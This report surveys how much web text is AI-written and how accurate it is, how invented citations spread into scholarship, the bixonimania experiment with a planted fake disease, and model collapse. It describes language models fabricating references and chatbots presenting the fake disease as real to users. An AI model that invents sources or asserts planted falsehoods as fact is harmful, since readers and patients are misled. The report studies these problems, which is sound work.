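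## How much of the web is written with AI, and is it less accurate?

AI's effect on the accuracy of the web depends on how much of the text it writes and whether that text is wrong more often than text written by people. Researchers have measured the amount several times, with results ranging from 10% to 50%. All of these are far below the estimate Europol, the European Union's police agency, made in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which is cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Far fewer studies have tested accuracy, and the main one was small.

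All of these estimates rely on detectors, programs that use patterns of wording to estimate whether a language model wrote or edited a text. Most use pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of public web pages about once a month. Its archive is also a major source of training text for language models, so the estimates are relevant to how later models are trained.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated AI's share of all crawlable pages, old and new, from a sample of 5.1 million. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the digital marketing agency Graphite, covered only new material.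 *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites with mostly AI-generated text.

| Source | What it counts | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
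| Dolezal and colleagues | One English page from each newly archived site | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, if mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |

### Old pages and new pages

Much of the variation in estimates arises because some cover everything online today, including pages people wrote in 2009, while others cover only newly published pages. In a single sample, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of all pages, but in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

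The distinction between new pages and all pages also helps explain how AI's share of the web can keep rising long after its share of new articles has leveled off. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Suppose new pages replace a quarter of all pages each year and half of the new pages are AI-written. If AI's share of all pages starts at 11%, about the level that the growth rates imply for January 2025, it reaches 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 21% after one year and 28% after two. Under these assumptions, the growth slows every year and the share never passes 50%.

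In a study of about 34,000 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, He and Govindan found that the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written on 14% of the sites. When they randomly shuffled the dates, only about 1% of the sites met the same test.

The estimates also depend on what each study counted. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a national newspaper counted the same as a small business. This raises the AI share if small sites use AI more, as they seem to. Graphite counted only articles and lists, which companies often publish to attract visitors from search engines, and left out other pages, such as product pages. He and Govindan required at least 15 pages of prose from each site and did not count sites where AI had only polished what people wrote. By contrast, the 24% from Visokay and colleagues includes pages that people drafted and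 a model revised.

Comparing only English pages widens the gap between two estimates of how much of the web is written with AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English, though the second figure is much less certain. Their 33% is more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues reported for English pages from the same archive, a month apart, using the same detector, Open Pangram.

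The two results differ partly because Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other standard page elements and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that without these steps the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still above 10%. The two teams probably also set the detector differently, since it flagged about 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages in the Pew sample and 4.5% of pre-2022 English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample. The remaining difference comes from how each team treated the detector's mistakes.

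### Correcting for detector errors

A detector misses some AI-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If *p* is the true share of AI-written pages, *s* the fraction of them that the detector catches, and *e* the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

f = ps + (1 − p)e, so that p = (f − e)/(s − e)

Open Pangram catches about 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one standard benchmark. If a detector with that detection rate and a 4.5% false alarm rate flags 20% of pages, this implies that the true share is 23%. If it flags 6%, the implied share is only 2%. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above that.

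Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured the false alarm rate by running their detectors on pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-written text, and counting every flag as a mistake. The rate varied widely and reached 28.5% for Open Pangram on bilingual pages. A newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 of these old pages, which supports their assumption that the earlier flags were errors. To find how much AI text the detectors miss, they used text of known origin. They estimated these error rates together with the AI share, separately for different kinds of pages, and arrived at an overall AI share of 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

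The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Nobody has a large set of recent pages known to be human-written, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or a detector that increasingly flags human writing, perhaps because people have begun to write like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. Other versions of the model that kept this assumption and let the AI share change over time gave 22.3% to 24.2%, and a version with no change in error rates gave 27.7%. When they let the false alarm rate drift continuously in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

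The result also depends heavily on one detector. In the latest crawls, among pages that both detectors examined, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of those that Open Pangram flagged. False alarms by Open Pangram could explain this, but so could misses by Binoculars. Binoculars missed all of the test sites that He and Govindan made with several recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had used Binoculars for their own survey, so they treat their 21% estimate as a lower bound. Pangram's paid detector caught all 67 test sites from a commercial site builder that Binoculars had missed, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000 instead of about $300.

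Graphite averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles generated by three recent models. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten, which are probably common.

### Where the text is, and whether people read it

AI-written text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which gives a domain a high score when many well-linked domains link to it. The most central tier holds about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI-written text. The share was 27.5% in the least central tier, which consists of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The two least central tiers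 accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI-written text since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explained little of this pattern.

Universities and governments use AI text much less than businesses do. In samples from early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov domains, 4.6% on .org and 9% on .com. The .gov figure is about five pages out of 669, and the same detector flagged 0.4% of .gov pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. After correcting for errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated about 6% for both .edu and .gov, and 29.5% for .com. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which Jenna Russell and others detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

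The share of pages written with AI is a poor measure of what people read, because some pages are never opened. PageRank gives a rough alternative because it equals the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each domain. Over the whole period since 2019, such a surfer would have spent 30% of the time in the most central tier, which holds only 4% of pages. Weighting the August 2026 estimates this way suggests that the surfer would find AI-written text on about 16% to 21% of pages, compared with 24% for the web as a whole. But real readers mostly don't click at random, and they spend much of their time on social media and in apps, which these crawls largely leave out.

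Search results are closer to what people see. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* found that pages with more than half AI text made up 12% of search results, and purely AI-generated pages about 3%. Human-written pages also ranked higher on average. Graphite concluded that AI content is not flooding Google, but comparing the 12% with AI's 50% share of new articles would exaggerate how well search engines filter out AI text, because search results include many old pages. AI's share of all existing pages is a better comparison. Pew put that share at 10% for English pages, which implies no filtering, but the corrected figure of 33% implies a good deal.

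In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to questions through Bing. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and 44% of the searches returned at least one such site in the top ten. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 versus 11.

### A test of accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. They drew 33 monthly samples of newly archived sites from August 2022 to May 2025 and used a detector to estimate how much of each sample was AI-generated. They then used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each site's text, leaving out opinions, predictions and vague statements.

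Fifty people recruited online checked the claims. The researchers gave each person the claims from five articles and told them to spend at least a minute or two searching for evidence on each claim and to consult established sources, such as major news organizations and government sites. The checkers marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped so that the researchers could measure agreement between checkers. Each month's error rate was the share of its claims that checkers marked as refuted.

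Months with more AI text did not have higher error rates, although they should have if AI text were making the web less accurate. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19), with a p-value of 0.27, meaning that if AI text and error rates were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 27% of the time.

The test was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Fifty people checking five articles each can cover at most 250 articles, or about eight a month, so each month's error rate is based on fewer than 40 claims. If 5% of claims are false, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. If AI-written text were wrong 10% of the time and human text 5%, the overall error rate would rise by only 1.75 points (0.35 × 5) as AI's share rose from zero to 35%. The expected correlation between AI's share and the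 error rate would be about 0.13, but with 33 months of data, a correlation must be about 0.34 to be statistically significant. A test of this size would detect the doubled error rate roughly one time in ten.

Counting only refuted claims may also miss the errors that language models are most prone to. An invented detail about an obscure person or a small town is hard to refute, so a checker would probably mark it as lacking evidence rather than count it as an error. Comparing months is also unreliable because anything else that changed over those three years could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one. Comparing AI-written and human-written pages from the same month would avoid this problem, but Dolezal and colleagues report only the monthly correlation for accuracy.

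One direct comparison, in a much narrower setting, found fewer false claims in AI-written text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared human and AI-written reviews of 30 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2021. The human reviews contained an average of 0.32 false claims each, and the AI-written ones between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. Another language model judged which claims were false, and it may have been biased toward text like its own. The result also may not apply to web articles, because a reviewer works from the paper under review, while a model writing a web article may have no source.

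The earlier formula for a mix of human and AI text gives a limit on how much AI can have changed the web's average accuracy so far, even without a good measurement. With 24% of pages AI-written, a gap of three percentage points between the human and AI error rates would move the overall rate by only about 0.7 points, up or down. A small change in the average can still hide serious harm on particular subjects, especially where most search results are AI-written.

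### Similarity, tone and public belief

Dolezal and colleagues tested five other fears about AI text in the same way, and surveyed 853 American adults about all six.

| Fear | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More falsehoods | Refuted claims | −0.19 | 0.27 | 65% or 75% |
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
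| Artificial cheerfulness | Pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| More padding | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| A uniform style | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

The survey result on falsehoods is uncertain because the published shares add up to 110% (75.1% agreed, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% disagreed). If only one share is wrong, a majority of respondents still agreed, either 65% or 75%.

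Similarity and positive tone both rose with AI's share, and both results hold under a stricter standard that accounts for running six tests. In a direct comparison, AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. Both groups were still very diverse, scoring 0.070 for AI-written pages and 0.053 for the others on a scale where identical texts score 1. The difference in tone was much larger, with average positivity scores of 0.70 for AI-written pages and 0.34 for the others.

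AI may not be the only cause of either difference. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. Advertising copy tends to be cheerful and repetitive whoever writes it. If AI has mainly made such copy cheaper to produce, the web could become more uniform and upbeat even if no writer changed style.

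The public's belief that falsehoods are multiplying may not contradict the accuracy test. The survey asked whether people were encountering incorrect information more often, and they may be encountering it in chatbots or on social media, which the test did not cover. People with an unfavorable view of AI's effect on society were more likely to agree with the fears. Across all six questions, excluding neutral answers, 91% of their responses agreed, compared with 71% of everyone else's. People who rarely used AI were also more likely to agree than regular users (88% versus 76%).

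## How do invented sources come to be accepted as real?

References are easier to check than most writing, because a cited article either exists or does not. They also let readers rely on a claim without testing it, so a reference can make an error seem authoritative. In citation laundering, an unsupported or invented claim gains apparent authority as successive sources repeat and cite it. People laundered citations long before AI, but language models can supply invented sources in large numbers.

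### From a hallucination to a database entry

A model asked for literature on a narrow topic may combine the names of real specialists, a real journal and a likely title into a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one such reference, to a 2022 review of single-session therapy, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. The three supposed authors had written together on similar subjects, and the volume and page numbers were plausible. The DOI, a code that publishers assign to each article, began like the journal's real DOIs but led nowhere.

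An author then has to cite the invented source. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert from the search engine Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint, a paper posted without peer review, that he had put online in 2021, but the reference listed it as published in *Nature*. One of the dental paper's authors traced the error to a ChatGPT suggestion that had slipped in during drafting, and said it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the paper two months after Cabanac reported the error. If the model had also invented the cited author, nobody would have received an alert.

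Reviewers rarely catch invented references because they mostly judge a paper's argument. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a median of 39 references per paper at three leading conferences on language processing. Checking that many at two minutes each would take a reviewer well over an hour. Without checking, only someone who knows the literature closely would suspect one invented title among 38 real ones.

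Scholarly search engines may list an invented work once a published paper cites it. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two later papers cite. An author who looks up the reference will find this entry, which wrongly suggests that the paper is real. A language model that searches the same database can also pick up the reference.

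Sometimes a document with the invented title appears online. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that a cited paper was missing from the proceedings where it was supposed to be, but they found a document with its title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures, and it used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the day the citing paper was due.

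### Circular citation before AI

In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name the student had made up. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and a Wikipedia editor cited one of the newspaper articles as evidence for it, as the *New Yorker* reported in 2014. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had already named this kind of loop "citogenesis".

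Wikipedia's edit history is public, so people could check that the student's edit came before the newspaper articles. A chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record, so nobody can easily tell whether a model invented a reference or found it somewhere.

Scholars also copied references from one another without reading the works. In 2003 the engineers Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of one well-known paper and found misprints in 196 of them, but only 45 distinct misprints. They reasoned that each distinct misprint came from someone who wrote out the reference themselves, while repeats came from people who copied it. That suggests only about 45/196, or 23%, of those who cited the paper had consulted it. The true share could be higher, because some people read a paper and still copy its details from another list.

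How far an invented reference spreads depends on how often people copy it. If each paper that cites it leads on average to *r* further papers that do so, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1

Suppose each citation of an invented reference leads, through copying, to an average of *r* further citations. If *r* is 0.1, 1,000 invented references lead to about 1,111 citations in all, and almost all the damage comes from new inventions. If *r* is 0.9, they lead to 10,000, and most of the damage comes from copying. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing until someone intervenes. Researchers have documented individual cases of copying but have not measured *r*, so the evidence that invented references are numerous is much stronger than the evidence that they spread widely.

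### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and searched scholarly databases for each title. About 95% matched at once. They then used a language model to exclude references to non-academic sources and reread badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

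A title may go unmatched because the work is obscure or the software misread the reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as invented. They took the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use as the ordinary rate of failure, and counted only the excess:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 1.0% of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% do now, for example, the estimate is 0.3%.

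| Archive | Contents | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 19.2 million (a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

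If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025. SSRN had by far the highest rate, but nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, which is much larger.

The estimate depends on the ordinary failure rate staying constant. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, which supports that assumption, but authors may since have cited more datasets, blogs or local journals that databases miss. If this added 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate in PubMed Central, it would account for more than a third of the 0.27% estimated there.

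Other features of the method lower the estimate. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, even if the work itself cannot be found. An invented reference therefore counts as real once enough papers have copied it, so the method misses the most successful cases of citation laundering.

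### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found far fewer invented references in an audit that the *Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. They searched 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published from January 2023 to February 2026, for references whose identifier led to a different work from the one named. If the named title was also missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, they classified the reference as fabricated.

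Researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January 1 and February 18, 2026. Review articles, which summarize other research and often inform medical guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

The audit by Topaz and colleagues implies a much lower rate of fabricated references in the same archive in late 2025 than Zhao and colleagues found. Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of the year. They could check about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of those references were fabricated, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August.

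The main reason is probably that the audit left out references without identifiers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so most invented references are likely to be among the other 28.5 million. If both estimates were exactly right, about 1.1% of the references without identifiers would have to be invented, which is plausible. The audit also estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but it did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed.

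### Checks by hand

Smaller studies can examine each suspicious reference individually. Sakai and colleagues checked papers from three series of language-processing conferences, and Bienz and colleagues checked four conferences on high-performance computing. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) covers research on computing education, including a large annual symposium. Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI on a random sample of articles, books and conference papers from five large publishers.

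| Source | Earlier papers with an invented reference | Later papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 20 (0.28%) in 2024 | 275 (2.59%) in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | None in 2021 | 13 of 353 (3.7%) in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues, symposium only | 3 in 2025 | 7 in 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Not measured | At least 65 of about 4,000 (1.6%) in 2025 |

Naddaf and Quill calculate that if their rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. They checked only the 100 publications that software had ranked most suspicious, so the true number in their sample could be higher. Small publishers, which have less money for checking, were not in the sample.

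These studies also show that suspicion is often misplaced. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 proved to contain an invented reference. Denny and colleagues began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30. Many of the others were real works with missing authors, unusual formatting or errors in the publisher's own database. Of the 30, only 13 were wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some false authors, so they would all have passed a search for the title alone.

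Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that on arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with some, but no more than 10%, unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Invented references are therefore not mainly the work of a few people producing wholly fake papers, and removing the worst papers would leave most of the problem in place.

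### Why a count cannot prove the cause of one case

Language models are the most likely main cause of the increase. The increase began after their release, and Bienz and colleagues found no invented references in any of the 2021 papers they examined. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates in papers whose wording suggested AI use. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and invented references was 0.44, so differences in AI use statistically account for about a fifth of the variation in invented references between subfields.

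The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. To explain the delay, Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That cannot explain the same delay on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that authors began to rely on AI tools that search for literature and write the reference list as well as the prose.

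None of this establishes where a particular reference came from. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that Topaz and colleagues showed that certain references match no known work, which could also result from deliberate fraud. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across a whole archive, but their estimate does not identify the individual references responsible for it. If 1.3% of references go unmatched and 1.0% did before, ten of every 13 unmatched references would probably have gone unmatched anyway.

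Fraud also explains some invented references, which come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality manuscripts. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (2026) dates these businesses to the 1960s and notes that their papers often had invented references. The *Lancet* audit found two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. This pattern suggests a paper mill, but paper mills can also use language models.

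An honest author may also have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors for an invented reference alone. Disclosure rules do not reliably show whether AI supplied a reference either. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to acknowledge AI use, but no paper acknowledged using it for references. One paper, whose authors had disclosed only help with grammar, cited a real work through a link carrying a ChatGPT tag.

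### How much screening stops

ArXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable but do not systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of invented references than in accepted ones, reaching 2.2% by August 2025. Moderators turned away many papers with invented references, probably because those papers had other faults, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in all submissions passed moderation.

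Journal review removed few of the invented references in the papers it accepted. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so the figure leaves out any cases where editors caught invented references and rejected the paper.

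Publishers may well be stopping more fake references than the 85.3% figure suggests. Alison Johnston, an editor of a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. The head of Grounded AI said that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, although the company sells this software and some flags are false alarms.

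Corrections have been rare. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, although many of those papers were only months old. Topaz told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that fabricated references already in print will not disappear when AI improves.

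Newer models may invent fewer references. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, although it still got authors and DOIs wrong. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test of medical advice from models that are now old, the share of invented references ranged from none to a third. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, gave 47 references, all real. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none either, but 85% of its citations were vague mentions of guidelines that a reader could not look up.

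### Bixonimania

In one experiment, an invented disease spread from the web to a peer-reviewed journal. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 she and her team made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and then in two papers on a preprint server.

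The papers contained warnings that any attentive reader would notice. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. One paper stated that it was entirely made up and that its 50 patients did not exist. The acknowledgments thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*. The disease's name was also wrong for an eye condition, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric ones.

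Chatbots were soon describing bixonimania as a real disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids.

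Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. She did not publish how often this happened, so the experiment shows that chatbots could make the mistake but not how many patients they might have misled.

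Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers largely to training on text from Common Crawl, but the dates suggest that retrieval was more important at first. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Retrieval is also especially vulnerable to an invented word because only the planted pages contain it, whereas a false claim about conjunctivitis would have appeared among thousands of sound pages.

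The disease entered the medical literature in November 2024, when the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The paper reported on 250 real patients with dark circles around the eyes, but it cited one of the fake preprints and mentioned bixonimania in passing as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that even this passing mention made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed article now supported the preprint.

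*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after a reporter from *Nature* asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says the editors no longer trusted the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The reference to the fictitious disease had stood for 16 months, and no reviewer, editor or database had caught it.

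Retests in 2026 gave inconsistent results. Futurism reports that in March ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or pseudoscientific label, but a few days later described it as real. Several chatbots began to answer correctly after *Nature* published the story in April. By then, prominent web articles explained the hoax, so the improvement does not show that the models had become better at recognizing fake diseases that nobody has exposed.

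A widely shared thread then made an unfounded claim about the experiment itself, that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day, which is unrelated to bixonimania. People who deliberately plant falsehoods for profit or politics use some of the same methods as Osmanovic Thunström, but leave out the warnings that Osmanovic Thunström included.

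### Invented scholars and AI-written encyclopedias

When models invent an article, they often invent its authors too. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the authors named in arXiv papers' references to existing publication records. Authors named in invented references were 22% less likely to match one. A reader of Retraction Watch described a 2025 materials science article that credits one of its sources to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", the usual placeholder names in English. Searching reference lists for that pair turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles.

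When the names in invented references matched real people, those people tended to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that they had 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors. Invented references may distort who gets credit as well as what readers believe, and the people credited may never find out.

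Invented sources can also gain acceptance through AI-written reference works, because one model can cite another's output. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The citations appeared mainly in answers on obscure subjects, and one answer repeated claims about a British historian that the newspaper had already debunked.

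An AI-written encyclopedia can be accurate, and ChatGPT did name it as its source. But as with other shared errors, a reader who consults both may take them for independent sources. The *Guardian* asked only a few questions and did not choose them at random, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT relies on such an encyclopedia.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference to a real work can still mislead, because the work may not support the sentence that cites it. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, call such references "contextually unsupported" and warn that they can distort medical recommendations as fabricated ones can. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that researchers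 are far from being able to detect them.

Misrepresenting real sources was common before language models. In 2025, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical journals and found that about 17% of statements attributed to a source misrepresented it, roughly half of them seriously. If 8% of citations seriously misrepresent their source and 0.27% name a source that does not exist, the first problem is about 30 times as common in medicine as the second. Most of this evidence describes human authors, so it does not show whether AI has made them more or less careful.

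An unsupported citation is harder to detect because a checker must get the whole source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Suppose a paper says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial. The trial may have found the effect only in patients over 70, or measured blood pressure rather than strokes. A database search would confirm the title, authors and DOI but wouldn't reveal either problem.

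Checking only whether a reference exists could hide some errors. An invented reference at least shows a careful reader that nobody consulted the source. An author whose software flags one might ask a model for a real reference to replace it, without reconsidering the sentence it was meant to support. The paper would then pass the check, but the claim would be no better supported than before.

Language models can also help with the harder check, because they can compare a claim with the full text of its source far faster than a person can. The two studies of citations in Google's AI Overviews used software to make this comparison, though their results on health claims differed widely. Such a tool could flag the ten most doubtful citations in a paper, but an editor would still have to read those sources.

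## Do models get worse when they are trained on AI-written text?

Models deteriorate when they train only on the output of earlier models. They deteriorate much less when human-written text stays in the mix, and they can improve if something reliable checks the AI-written text first. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety over successive generations of such training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes it from data poisoning, where someone deliberately plants harmful text, because model collapse needs no attacker. AI-written text now appears on perhaps a quarter of crawlable web pages, where it can become training data for later models. Developers also deliberately generate synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces.

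### The original argument and experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024), the best-known account of the problem, describes two stages of collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in its training data. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

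Three kinds of error build up over the generations. The main one is statistical error, which occurs because a finite sample leaves out some of what a model could have produced, so the next model is not trained on it. A model may also be unable to represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Such a model treats some impossible things as possible, or the reverse. Finally, the training procedure can introduce errors even with unlimited data and a flexible model.

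Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. For every passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model then wrote the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process.

They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles reduced OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without the original articles got worse, though they still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before training on the articles. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles for each generation,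 the decline was minor.

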